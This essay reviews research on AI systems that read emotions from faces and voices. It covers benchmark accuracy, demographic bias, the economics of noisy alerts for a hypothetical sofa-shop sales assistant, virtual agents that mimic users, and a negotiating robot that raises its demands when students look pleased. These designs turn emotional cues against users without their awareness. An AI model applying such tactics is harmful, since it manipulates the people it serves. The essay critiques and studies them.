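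Accuracy varied widely between datasets, with a top score of 79% on the easiest and about 50% on each of the two hardest. Most models recognised more than 80% of happy faces, but none recognised more than 43% of fearful faces or 21% of contemptuous ones. A shop could therefore rely on such a model more for detecting pleased customers than scornful ones.

Low scores can also result from how researchers word their prompts. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The benchmark's creators had concluded that general-purpose models were on average hardly better than chance. But one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had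 to add 22 more, each of which counted as an error.

Hallmen and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives a face $i$ and the other gives it $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if their ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Large disagreements cost more than small ones.

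Hallmen and colleagues focused on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, including elation and anger. Agreement between two experts on these emotions was 0.468, while eleven freely downloadable models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out their ratings. When the researchers instead asked the same models one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability each model gave to "yes", the average rose to 0.553. Every model then agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did, but only one beat the average judgement of three experts, which scored 0.563.

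The benchmark also included Hume AI's commercial face software. For the five clearest emotions, the software agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would, with a score of 0.463. That is a good result for the product, but across all 40 emotions, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.202. For interest, one of the scores in the sample readout on Hume AI's sales page, a separate measure of the experts' agreement was slightly below chance. A salesperson would therefore have learned little even from a perfect imitation of one expert's interest ratings.

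Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record how an expression looks to observers. The people in the portraits don't exist, so they have no feelings for the software to detect. When the researchers used photographs of real people posing, the gain from the yes-or-no method was small and varied by model.

### Voices in natural and acted speech

The Interspeech competition tested software on 3,200 podcast clips, 400 for each of eight emotions. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The winning system, by Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, was right 43% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.43. The best team in the previous competition of this kind scored a macro-F1 of about 0.35.

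The test uses equal numbers of clips for each emotion, which makes it harder than ordinary conversation, where some emotions are rare. A single model built by Feng and colleagues labelled about 55% of clips correctly on a set with a more natural mix. Some emotions were scarce in their training data, which contained 29,243 neutral clips but only 1,120 fearful ones.

Software doesn't always read emotions accurately, even when actors perform them. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, tested three older Gemini models on clips of actors. For tone of voice, the models were right 36%, 45% and 47% of the time, compared with 45% for people. For body gestures, the models scored between 60% and 71%, compared with 77% for people.

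People recognised pleasant and unpleasant gestures equally well, but the models did worse on the unpleasant ones, getting only 51–59% right. They never recognised a person acting hurt. In the voice test, all three models recognised every disappointed speaker, but they also labelled jealous and sneaky speakers as disappointed. There were only about 40 clips of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An AI sales assistant with this bias would tend not to recognise the displeasure of the customers who most wanted it to stop.

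### Observers' labels and people's own reports

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) asked whether software trained on listeners' labels can predict what speakers say they feel. They trained models on the podcast clips and tested them on two other collections. In one, speakers rated their own valence and arousal after giving natural monologues. In the other, speakers acted out conversations and rated themselves after watching their recordings.

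The researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $x$ is the software's rating, $y$ is the rating it should match, $s_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. The result is 1 if the two always match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the software's ratings are consistently too high or too low. For a model that processed only sound, the results were:

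| Speech | Compared with | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monologues | Listeners' ratings | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Natural monologues | Speakers' own ratings | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Acted conversations | Listeners' ratings | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Acted conversations | Speakers' own ratings | 0.53 | 0.42 |

In the natural monologues, the software estimated fairly well how excited a speaker sounded, but not how excited the speaker felt. Human listeners' arousal ratings also showed no agreement with the speakers' own, and agreement on valence was only about 0.3. Software trained on these listeners' ratings would have reproduced their errors even if it had learned the ratings perfectly.

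Acting is probably only part of the reason for the better match in the conversations. Speakers who watch themselves on video before giving a rating may report how they looked and sounded rather than how they felt.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that software estimated valence much better in passages that a language model rated as personally significant to the speaker. The same model's valence estimates, based on the words alone, reached a CCC of 0.8 for the most significant passages in the monologues and 0.7 for those in the conversations. For the least significant passages in the monologues, the CCC was close to zero. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, and the finding doesn't extend to arousal.

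There is a similar gap when software reads faces. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model described the emotions of people working with a robot. In one study, its descriptions scored 0.860 for similarity in meaning to those of outside observers, and in another they scored 0.693 against people's own reports. Participants gave these reports after the task, so faulty memory may account for part of the difference.

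### What a face or voice adds to words

The sofa assistant already has the customer's words, so the shop needs to know how much accuracy a camera or microphone would add. Competition results mostly show how much words add to a voice instead. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) emphasise in the organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, that combining sound and text works well. Feng and colleagues raised their best sound-only macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 by adding a transcript. To find what a voice adds to words, they would also have needed the score for the transcript alone.

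El-Tawil and colleagues tested sound and text separately on the natural monologues. Sound scored 0.48 and text 0.11 in predicting listeners' ratings of arousal, while text did better on valence, scoring up to 0.64 compared with 0.42 for sound. A voice therefore adds a good deal of information about how energetic someone seems. But this information did not help predict how energetic the speakers said they felt, and text was at least as good as sound at predicting their valence. A system that combined sound and text might still do better than either alone.

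The eight emotions in the competition do not include hesitation. A low score for recognising disgust or fear is poor evidence about whether software can detect a long pause before a "yes", because timing a silence is much easier than naming a feeling.

The face benchmarks by Zhang and Hallmen use silent still pictures, so they can't show what a camera adds to a conversation. Piterman and colleagues describe film-based tests of social understanding on which AI models have matched or beaten people. The films combine speech, voices and faces, so the researchers can't tell which of these the models relied on. A fair test would give the same model the transcript with and without the customer's face and compare its predictions of what the customer says or does next.

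### Differences between groups of people

An average score can hide unequal treatment of different groups. In a 2018 study recounted by Prégent, Lauren Rhue ran two commercial systems on more than 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ gave Black players more negative emotion scores on average than white players, and Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous. A sales assistant with this bias would treat Black customers as hostile more often than white customers. *Automated emotion recognition in marketing research* (Bohorquez Camacho, Lichters and Amor, 2025) reports that Microsoft withdrew its face service in 2023 over concerns about accuracy and discrimination.

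Newer systems may score better overall without having narrowed such gaps. The 61.55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 43% for the Interspeech winner combine results for everyone in the test. If nine tenths of the faces in a benchmark belong to young people and the rest to older people, a new model could gain 5 percentage points on the young, lose 20 on the old and still improve its overall score by 2.5 points. Researchers have to score each group separately to see whether the gaps have narrowed.

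Many test sets also leave out some groups of people. Most of the people in Dupré and colleagues' videos were white, and the oldest were 45, so the results are weak evidence of how well software would read a retired customer. El-Tawil and colleagues used only English recordings. Feng and colleagues note that people may express emotion differently depending on their sex and age, and suggest training software to predict both along with emotion. That might make the software more accurate, but the shop would then be inferring even more about its customers.

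Prégent mentions Parkinson's disease, depression and autism as conditions that can make it hard for people to express or recognise emotions. Software trained on the faces of people without Parkinson's could mistake a keen customer who has it for a bored one. A benchmark would reveal this error only if it included enough people with the condition and reported their results separately.

Even a correct reading can lead to unfair treatment. Prégent describes a $900 million programme at US airports that flagged passengers who showed stress or fear. It more often flagged people from groups with more reason to be nervous around the authorities. They may really have been stressed, but stress was not a reliable sign of a threat. Bohorquez Camacho and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Pricer in which people on video calls showed more anxiety when their own webcams were on. A shop could similarly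 mistake a customer's unease about its camera for doubts about a sofa.

### What a noisy alert is worth to the sofa shop

Suppose that the sofa customer is hesitating in 5% of the moments the software checks. It detects 70% of these, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 involve hesitation and trigger 35 correct alerts. The other 950 trigger 95 false ones. The probability that an alert is right is therefore

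$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{35}{130} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three in four alerts are wrong, even though the software catches most hesitation and is rarely wrong at any given moment. Still, an alert raises the probability that the person is hesitating about fivefold, which can be enough to make money if mistakes cost little.

Suppose the assistant responds to an alert by asking whether the customer would like to check anything. If the customer is hesitating, the question earns the shop $10 on average. If not, it slightly annoys the customer and costs the shop $1 in lost sales. Over 1,000 moments, the shop gains $350 from 35 correct alerts and loses $95 on 95 false ones, leaving $255. If the assistant instead offers a discount, and each unnecessary one costs $50, the false alerts cost $4,750. Each well-timed discount would then have to bring in about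 $136 on average for the shop to break even.

The sensor is also of no use when mistakes cost too little. If an unnecessary question cost nothing, the assistant could ask it all the time and catch every hesitating customer without a camera. With a gain of $10 for a well-timed question, the alerts are worth using only if a badly timed question costs between about 18 cents and $3.68. If it costs less, the assistant does better by asking constantly, and if it costs more, the assistant should never ask.

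Repeated readings can make up for noise. Suppose 5% of customers have a doubt that lasts for the whole conversation, and the software checks each customer several times with the same error rates. After one alert, the probability that the customer has a doubt is 27%. After two alerts in a row it is 72%, and after three it is 95%. This works only if the errors are independent. A customer with a naturally furrowed brow may trigger a false alarm at every check, in which case the repeated alerts add no information.

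The shop can also test two responses to an alert on thousands of customers and keep the one that sells more sofas. If a response affects only customers who really are hesitating, false alerts reduce its average effect to 27% of its effect on those customers. The shop then needs about 14 times as many conversations ($1/0.27^2$) to detect the effect as it would without false alerts, which is feasible for a large online platform but not for a small furniture shop.

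Bohorquez Camacho and colleagues describe a study by Krause and Franke, who used face-reading software to track the moods of people designing their own products. The participants started out in a good mood and then became frustrated, and many gave up. Those who got past this point ended up pleased. A company that knows about this dip in mood may not need a camera, because it can offer everyone help halfway through.

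### When accuracy is the danger

Better software would remove the objection that emotion sensing is inaccurate, but Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that it would create a different problem. Farina imagines a recommendation system that a platform has set up to keep people on its site. The system learns that one user stays longer when angry, and which articles make that user angry, so it supplies more of them. The user doesn't know why the articles appear.

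The argument depends on how emotions affect decisions. On one view, moral judgements are emotional reactions that people justify afterwards, so anyone who can produce the emotion controls the judgement. On a weaker view, emotions make people notice what they value, so provoking anger changes which values they have in mind when they decide. Farina concludes that on both views the system restricts people's autonomy, because it interferes with their ability to check whether an action fits their own goals.

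Farina argues that people can lose autonomy even when nobody forces them to act, because surroundings can shape a choice without the person noticing. Farina claims only that such manipulation is possible for some people some of the time. The more serious gap is that recognising an emotion accurately does not ensure that a system can use it. The system in the example must also be able to provoke anger, and that anger must lead to the behaviour the platform wants.

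Manipulation doesn't strictly require software that reads faces and voices accurately. Farina's system could work from clicks and scrolling speed, and a shop that tests its responses on thousands of customers can profit from alerts that are mostly wrong. Farina accepts that today's imperfect tools already allow some manipulation. Greater accuracy would matter most for targeting individuals, because the system would no longer need to average over many people.

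Prégent focuses on privacy and asks what would be wrong with "fully functional" systems, which could reliably tell what a person feels but don't yet exist. If the technology improved, rules based on its errors and biases would lose much of their justification, but the loss of privacy would remain or get worse. Developers trying to improve accuracy can also make the technology more intrusive by adding more sensors and even headsets that record brain activity.

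A customer whom the sofa assistant wrongly labels as doubtful can complain about the mistake. If the assistant correctly detects a doubt the customer was trying to hide, and uses it to close the sale, the customer would instead have to object that the shop had no right to look, or no right to use what it found.

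## Virtual agents that mirror the user's movements or tone

Software that misreads feelings can still accurately measure how a person moves. A virtual character can respond directly to those movements, for instance by nodding a few seconds after the listener nods. People often copy one another's posture and gestures without noticing, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. In some experiments, people liked someone more when that person copied them.

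### The digital chameleon experiment

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a computer could gain influence by copying people. According to *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005), 69 students put on virtual reality headsets and saw the head and shoulders of a computer-generated speaker, who talked for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the speaker repeated each student's own head movements four seconds later. For the other half, it repeated the previous participant's.

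The students then filled in a questionnaire. *Co-ordination of Head Nods* (Zhang and Healey, 2019), which later reused it, lists four items on the policy, such as whether it was workable and needed, and 13 on the speaker, such as whether it seemed honest and warm. Students whose movements the speaker copied agreed more with the argument and rated the speaker more favourably. The agreement items come closer to measuring persuasion than asking how persuasive a speaker seemed. But students answered them only after the speech, so the results show a difference between the two groups, not how much any one student's opinion changed.

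Attention may explain part of the effect. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), students in the comparison group sometimes turned so far that they could no longer see the speaker, while students whose movements were copied on average did not.

Eight students noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee excluded them from the analysis. In *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons* (2007), they recalled that almost nobody had noticed. But only about 35 students had a speaker that copied them, so if all eight came from that group, nearly one in four noticed. Excluding them could also have biased the comparison by removing the most observant or sceptical students from one group while keeping similar students in the other.

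The experiment tested real-time feedback in which the software measured the student's movements and reproduced them, skipping the step of the sensing loop that infers what the person feels. The replayed movements served as a sham-signal control, because both speakers moved like a real person but only one responded to the student watching. The experiment did not test Rosenberg's feedback controller, because the mirroring speaker copied every movement regardless of its effect and never changed its argument.

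### Later tests of copying

Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, ran two experiments in which people took turns describing photographs with life-sized virtual women on a screen. In the first, 50 participants each met one woman who mirrored their head and torso movements, with a delay of one or three seconds, and another who replayed recorded movements. The average rapport rating was 0.69 for the mirroring woman and 0.63 for the other. This difference was statistically significant on its own (p = .02), but would not have been after correcting for the number of ratings. None of the seven other ratings, including trust, differed significantly.

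Hale and Hamilton registered their analysis for the second experiment in advance. They calculated that 40 participants would give them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. This time copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. The participants also walked through a virtual maze where the women offered directions, which is a more direct test of influence than ratings. Participants followed the advice about 63% of the time whether or not the woman had copied them. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their earlier finding may have been a false positive. A smaller effect could still exist, since trust was slightly higher for the women who copied (p = .06).

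Neither experiment included a persuasive speech, so Zhang and Healey (2018), in *Human, Chameleon or Nodding Dog?*, provide a more direct test. They recreated the 2005 experiment with a full-body virtual speaker and compared three kinds of nodding: copies of the listener's nods, replays of a previous listener's nods, and the movements of the actor who had recorded the speech. Listeners' ratings of persuasiveness did not differ between the three kinds.

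The following year, Zhang and Healey tried again with 54 students and, in most trials, a live speaker. One student read out a short speech about student ID cards while another watched a virtual version of the speaker through a headset. Listeners agreed slightly more when the software replaced the speaker's nods with copies of their own than when it showed the speaker's natural nods (p = .031). But they found no significant difference between copied and replayed nods, the comparison that had produced the 2005 result. Four outcomes and four conditions allowed 24 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance even if nodding made no difference. Zhang and Healey call their evidence for an effect of copying weak.

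*Mechanical Chameleons* (Jonell, Deichler and colleagues, 2021) measured influence by how many of a robot's suggestions people accepted. Participants ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and a robot then suggested three changes to the order. On average, they accepted 1.5 changes from a robot that copied their head movements and facial expressions after four seconds, 1.4 from one that replayed movements from another conversation and 1.6 from one that kept still. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. The robot also could not answer some questions, because a hidden operator chose its lines from a set of recordings.

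Copying also had no significant effect on how people perceived their communication when two people negotiated in virtual reality. Roth, Mal and colleagues (2018) added artificial copying to the movements of the negotiators' virtual characters, and most people did not notice it.

### The direction of copying

A character facing someone can copy a turn of the head in two ways. If the person turns to their left, a mirroring character turns to its own right, so both heads turn towards the same side of the room. A character that copies anatomically turns to its own left, so the heads turn towards opposite sides.

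A Dutch experiment published in 2020 compared mirroring with anatomical copying, in which the agent turns to its own left when the user turns left. A virtual man asked 117 participants about groceries for 10 to 15 minutes. He mirrored their head movements after two seconds, copied them anatomically, or replayed another participant's movements. The participants then rated him for qualities such as friendliness and intelligence. Those he had copied anatomically rated him lower than those he had not copied (p = .04) and those he had mirrored (p = .005). Mirroring scored highest, but its advantage over no copying was not significant in the planned analysis (p = .20).

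Both kinds of copying followed the participant's movements equally closely, so people can like a system less for responding to them in real time. The experiment did not measure persuasion.

*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) found that people were more likely to detect a virtual character that mirrored their head movements than one that copied them in the same direction or on a different axis. People tend to dislike someone they catch copying them, according to *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, a research review by Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023).

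### Why the results conflict

The length of the delay probably doesn't explain the failures. Hale and Hamilton's weak effect on rapport was clearer with a three-second delay than with a one-second delay, and their later experiment, which showed no effect, used three seconds. The direction of copying doesn't explain the failures either, because Hale and Hamilton used mirroring and a nod has no left or right.

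The kind of speaker may matter more. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Coordination of Nods in Dialogue*, suggests that copying works better when a live person controls the virtual body, because the body then gives richer nonverbal cues. But the 2005 speaker was a computer-generated head and shoulders, and it gave fewer cues than the full-body speaker that failed to reproduce its effect.

Copying a listener's movements may also not suit a speaker. When Zhang and Healey left a speaker's nods unaltered, listeners made more fast nods and fewer slow nods than speakers did. Listeners can use fast nods to show agreement or keep in time, while speakers also nod for emphasis. A speaker who copies a listener therefore nods like a listener, which could look attentive or odd depending on the speech and the animation.

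Chance is a simpler explanation, because the original experiment was small and later researchers measured many outcomes, which makes scattered positive results likely even if copying does very little. Zhang and Healey cite three later studies that found an effect of copying and three that did not consistently find one, but even the positive studies had mixed results. Hale and Hamilton describe experiments by Verberne and others in which copying increased liking and trust for one virtual character but not for another. In the 2007 study by Bailenson and Yee, 90 students shook hands through a motorised joystick before negotiating, and half of them unknowingly received a recording of their own handshake. Men liked a partner with a copied handshake more than women did.

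The original finding therefore remains possible. Copying may sometimes make a virtual character a little more likeable, but the evidence that it makes the character more persuasive is weak. Even a real effect would be smaller in use than in these experiments, because Hale and Hamilton, like Bailenson and Yee, excluded everyone who noticed the copying. Hale and Hamilton's first experiment excluded 11 of 36 people at a one-second delay and 1 of 26 at a three-second delay. A shop using such a character would have to count any sales it lost because customers noticed.

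Studies of human salespeople look more promising but are harder to interpret. Wicher and colleagues describe an experiment in a cosmetics shop in which customers spent more after an assistant copied their movements. An assistant who is told to copy customers knows they are doing it, and may also smile more or sound friendlier. Virtual characters avoid this problem, which may partly explain their weaker effects.

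Copying what people choose may work better than copying how they move. In *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation* (Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2025), participants picked their favourite of two paintings while sitting opposite someone secretly working for the researchers. Participants felt a strong sense of affiliation when this person usually picked the same painting. Copying only their pointing movements had a slight effect on liking, although this copying was anatomical, the kind that had backfired in the Dutch experiment. A virtual assistant selling sofas could agree with a customer's taste in fabrics without needing a camera.

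### Copying added to a language model

The early virtual speakers recited fixed scripts, but the virtual counsellor in *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to hold a spoken conversation. In some sessions it also copied the participant's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching about two to four seconds later. The researchers separately varied whether the model acknowledged the participant's feelings or used neutral, task-focused language. Each of the 20 participants tried all four combinations.

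Warmer wording raised the average empathy score from 44 to 51 (p = .013). When the virtual counsellor copied the participant's movements, the average was 49, compared with 46 when it didn't, but this difference was not significant (p = .27). The counsellor also seemed more human when it copied, a difference that was closer to significance (p = .052). However, the counsellor that didn't copy had only a standard idle animation, so any difference could come from extra movement rather than from matching the participant.

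In an exploratory analysis, women who were copied more rated the counsellor higher, while there was no significant link for men. The handshake experiment had found the stronger effect in men. The two experiments tested different kinds of copying, but their opposite gender patterns are a reason not to build a theory on either one. Participants also complained that the counsellor interrupted them when they paused to think, so better timing might have helped more than copied smiles.

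### Answering the tone of voice

A voice agent can respond to how someone sounds without imitating them. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (Jeong, Na and colleagues, 2026), 30 South Korean undergraduates wore a headset and talked to a virtual character. They read out 12 short lines, acting happy, sad or angry as instructed. Nine were emotionally neutral, such as a remark that heavy rain was expected the next day.

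In one condition, software classified the emotion in the student's voice and put a label such as "[Angry]" in front of the transcript, and the language model had instructions to respond to it. In the other, the model received only the words and had instructions to show empathy only if the words themselves were emotional. The character's appearance and voice were the same in both. Every student tried both versions and rated them on seven-point scales:

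| Rating | With emotion labels | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 5.89 | 4.64 |
| Dialogue quality | 5.44 | 4.63 |
| Rapport | 4.80 | 3.81 |
| Human-likeness | 4.53 | 3.75 |
| Interest and enjoyment | 5.66 | 5.89 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and 28 of the 30 students said they would prefer to use the version with emotion labels. The words-only version was rated more interesting and more attractive.

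The comparison favours the labels. The students had to express a mood that most of their lines did not contain, so the words-only model had almost no chance of responding to it. The two models also had different instructions about showing empathy. Jeong and colleagues suggest adding a version that looks for emotion in the text. The study had no sham-signal control, such as a version with labels from another student's recordings.

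The software was also given information that a commercial system would lack, namely which emotion the student was supposed to act. It checked only whether the estimated probability of that emotion exceeded 25%, and if not, it labeled the voice "neutral". It could therefore label a happy voice neutral, but never angry. Even so, it detected anger only 19% of the time, compared with 92% for happiness and 95% for sadness.

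Jeong and colleagues measured how students felt and how they perceived the character, but did not measure persuasion. The character gave a single reply to each line and did not try to change anyone's mind. Greater rapport might make a sales assistant more persuasive, but Jonell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ghazali and others in which a robot that copied people's head movements seemed more likeable without being more persuasive.

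## A negotiating robot and an interviewer that react to the user's face

Unlike the virtual character that responded to students' voices, a negotiator gains the points that the other side gives up, so it can use a person's expression against them. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan, 2025) describes a robot that bargains with people over fruit and changes its demands based on their facial expressions.

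### How the robot sets its demands

The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, has ten minutes to agree with a student on how to divide four watermelons, four bananas, four oranges and four apples. In one session, each orange is worth 12 points to the robot, each apple 8, each watermelon 4 and each banana 1. Each watermelon is worth 12 points to the student, each banana 8, each orange 4 and each apple 1. All the fruit is worth 100 points to each side. If the robot takes the oranges and apples and the student takes the rest, both get 80 points, but neither side is told what the other values.

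The two take turns making offers aloud. Before each offer, the robot calculates a target, which is the share of its 100 points that it will ask for. Keskin and colleagues first built a baseline robot whose target has two parts:

$$\text{target} = t^2\,T_{\text{time}} + (1-t^2)\,T_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of the ten minutes that has passed. The time part falls from about 0.9 to 0.4 as the deadline approaches. The behaviour part starts from the value of the robot's last offer, then goes down if the student has been conceding and up if the student has been demanding more. Early on, the result depends almost entirely on the behaviour part.

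The face-reading robot, which Keskin and colleagues call the Solver Agent, changes the behaviour part. From the moment it makes an offer until the student answers, a camera takes pictures of the student's face. For each picture, software estimates how certain it is that the face is sad, angry, neutral, happy or surprised. The robot averages these certainties over all the pictures and combines them into an emotion coefficient:

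$$P_E = \sum_{i=1}^{5} V_i\,\bar{F}_i$$

$\bar{F}_i$ is the average certainty for emotion $i$, and $V_i$ is its weight. *Solver Agent* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan), a 2021 poster on the same robot, gives weights of −0.33 for sadness, 0 for neutral and +0.33 for surprise. Surprise has a higher weight than happiness, so the robot treats a student's astonishment at an outrageous demand as more encouraging than a smile.

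The robot also keeps track of how closely the student responds to its bargaining. It sorts every move into a type, such as a concession or a selfish move. The awareness coefficient $P_A$ is the number of times the student changed type after the robot did, divided by the number of times the robot changed type. The behaviour part of the target is then

$$T_{\text{behaviour}} = U_{\text{last}} + P_A^2\,P_E - (1-P_A^2)\,\mu\,\Delta U$$

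where $U_{\text{last}}$ is what the robot's last offer was worth to it, $\Delta U$ is how much the student's recent offers have improved for the robot, and $\mu$ rises from 0.5 to 1 during the negotiation.

Squaring the awareness coefficient reduces the influence of the face. At $P_A = 0.5$, a quarter of the emotion coefficient reaches the target, and at $P_A = 0.25$ only a sixteenth does. The robot therefore gives little weight to the face of someone whose offers don't respond to its own. This is partly a defence against bluffing, since a student might look miserable to get a better deal.

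According to an extended abstract of *Solver Agent* (2021) by the same researchers, the robot demands more from someone who seems to be in a good mood and concedes more to someone who seems unhappy, to avoid frustrating them further. A student who smiles at an offer therefore gets a worse one next time. In the sofa shop, this would mean raising the price for customers who look pleased.

### One offer in numbers

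Suppose half the time has passed and the robot's last offer would have given it 80 points. The student's recent offers have improved by 8 points for the robot, so $\Delta U = 0.08$. The software rates the student's face as 60% surprised and 40% neutral, which gives $P_E = 0.6 \times 0.33 \approx 0.20$. With $P_A = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$, the behaviour part is

$$0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 - 0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.08 = 0.805$$

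The time part is 0.675 at this point, so the target is $0.25 \times 0.675 + 0.75 \times 0.805 \approx 0.77$, and the robot asks for about 77 points. If the face had been 60% sad instead, it would have asked for about 70, a difference of slightly less than the value of one apple.

If the student's face were completely neutral, the face-reading robot would ask for 73.5 points, while the baseline robot would ask for 72.4 in the same situation. The face-reading robot is tougher even when it detects no emotion, because the factor $1-P_A^2$ makes it reciprocate only three quarters of the student's concessions. Students tend to concede as a negotiation goes on, so this factor could raise the robot's score even without the camera.

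### What the robot gained

Twenty-eight university students negotiated with both robots, half of them meeting the face-reading one first. Scores are shares of the 100 points, and the last two rows are ratings from 1 to 9:

| Outcome | Face-reading robot | Baseline robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's score | 0.73 | 0.68 | .042 |
| Student's score | 0.77 | 0.79 | .302 |
| Number of offers | 14.96 | 19.39 | .048 |
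| Share of the time used | 0.41 | 0.51 | .093 |
| "Nao cared about my preferences" | 7.71 | 6.82 | .047 |
| Nao based its offers on my emotional state | 6.61 | 6.29 | not significant |

The face-reading robot won about 5 more points and needed fewer offers, with no significant loss for the students. They barely noticed it adapting to their expressions, perhaps because it never told them. Yet they felt that it cared more about their preferences, even though it asked for more when they looked pleased. If manipulation is defined by whether people are aware of the influence, these two perceptions together are a worse sign than the 5 points.

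The three significant results all have p-values between .04 and .05. Keskin and colleagues compared five negotiation outcomes and eight questionnaire answers, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for 13 comparisons. The 2021 poster reports the same scores for 28 students, so the 2025 paper describes the same experiment in more detail rather than replicating it.

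Even if the gain is real, face reading may not be the cause. Besides returning fewer concessions, the better robot had two other advantages over the baseline. It sorted students into types, such as selfish or conceding, and adjusted its strategy to fit. It also estimated what the student wanted and calculated which division would give the highest product of their two scores. It proposed this joint-gain offer if it was worth more to the robot than the offer it had planned.

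A joint-gain offer alone could produce the pattern in the table. Two negotiators can waste many offers trading watermelons for oranges before they discover that they value different fruit. A robot that detects this difference can raise its own score without lowering the student's, and finish sooner.

It is unclear how often the robot used these extra features. It used them only after a certain number of rounds, which Keskin and colleagues describe as the average length of a negotiation with a person. But they use the same symbol for the last five offers that the robot takes into account. If the features started after five rounds, they could have affected many of the negotiations. If they started much later, few negotiations would have lasted long enough to involve them, and more of the result would be due to the camera. The researchers also don't report how far the face readings moved the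 offers. They could have isolated the camera's contribution by giving the same robot another student's face scores.

### The same bargaining with a different face reader

A follow-up removes some of these confounds. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 students negotiated twice with a Nao robot over a shared holiday. The robot used the same bargaining strategy both times, and only its face-reading software differed. One version used a fixed neural network to estimate valence and arousal. The other adapted to the student's face during a six-minute practice session and then during the negotiation.

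The robot scored 0.75 with the adapting software and 0.73 with the fixed version. Students gave up some of their own points to benefit the robot in 37.4% of their moves with the adapting software, compared with 28.1% with the fixed version. Both differences remained significant after correction (p = .040). Students also rated the robot as more convincing with the adapting software (3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.32), but this rating came from a single question and the comparison was uncorrected.

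The concession rate is the more useful of these measures because it records what people did. But the result does not show that the adapting software read feelings more accurately. Nobody measured what the students felt, and the adapting software learned from labels that the fixed network had produced. Its arousal estimates were higher on average than the fixed network's and varied 5.7 times as much. As Keskin and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison can't separate better perception from a change in the scale of the output. Larger swings in the estimates might change how the robot bargains even if the estimates were meaningless.

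The new rule for using the signal also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the robot understanding the student's emotions. The robot now responds to changes in the student's expression since the previous reading. It adds the change in valence to the change in arousal, and leans towards holding firm if the total is zero or more. If a student becomes angry, valence might fall by 0.3 while arousal rises by 0.5. The total is +0.2, so the robot leans towards holding firm.

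A statistical test also didn't show that the extra concessions explained the robot's higher score. When the researchers looked only at each student's first negotiation, the differences in score and concessions were smaller, and the true differences could have been zero. Both versions of the robot used the camera, so the experiment can't show how well the robot would have done without one.

### An interviewer that learns from expressions

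The negotiating robot follows a rule its designers wrote in advance. The virtual interviewer in *Adapting virtual agent interaction style with reinforcement learning to enhance affective engagement* (Tamantini, Umbrico and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the feedback controller Rosenberg fears, because it learns which way of talking produces the target reaction.

The interviewer reads out a 32-item questionnaire about a person's readiness to change their habits, and the person answers each item with a number. Before each item, the system chooses a style, either concise and factual or supportive and motivational, and GPT-4 rewrites the item in that style. Only the wording changes, not the voice or the on-screen character.

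While the person listens and answers, software sorts each camera frame into one of seven expressions. Each has a fixed valence score:

| Expression | Valence score |
|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.76 |
| Surprise | +0.40 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Anger | −0.43 |
| Disgust | −0.60 |
| Sadness | −0.63 |
| Fear | −0.64 |

The reward for turn $t$ is the average score over its $T$ frames:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} V(e_k)$$

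where $e_k$ is the expression in frame $k$. These scores depend on the disputed assumption that each category of expression reveals a feeling.

The interviewer chooses a style using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that was first meant for clinical trials. A doctor with two treatments wants to give patients the better one, but has to try both to find out which it is. Thompson sampling balances these aims by choosing an option more often as the evidence for it grows, while still sometimes choosing the other.

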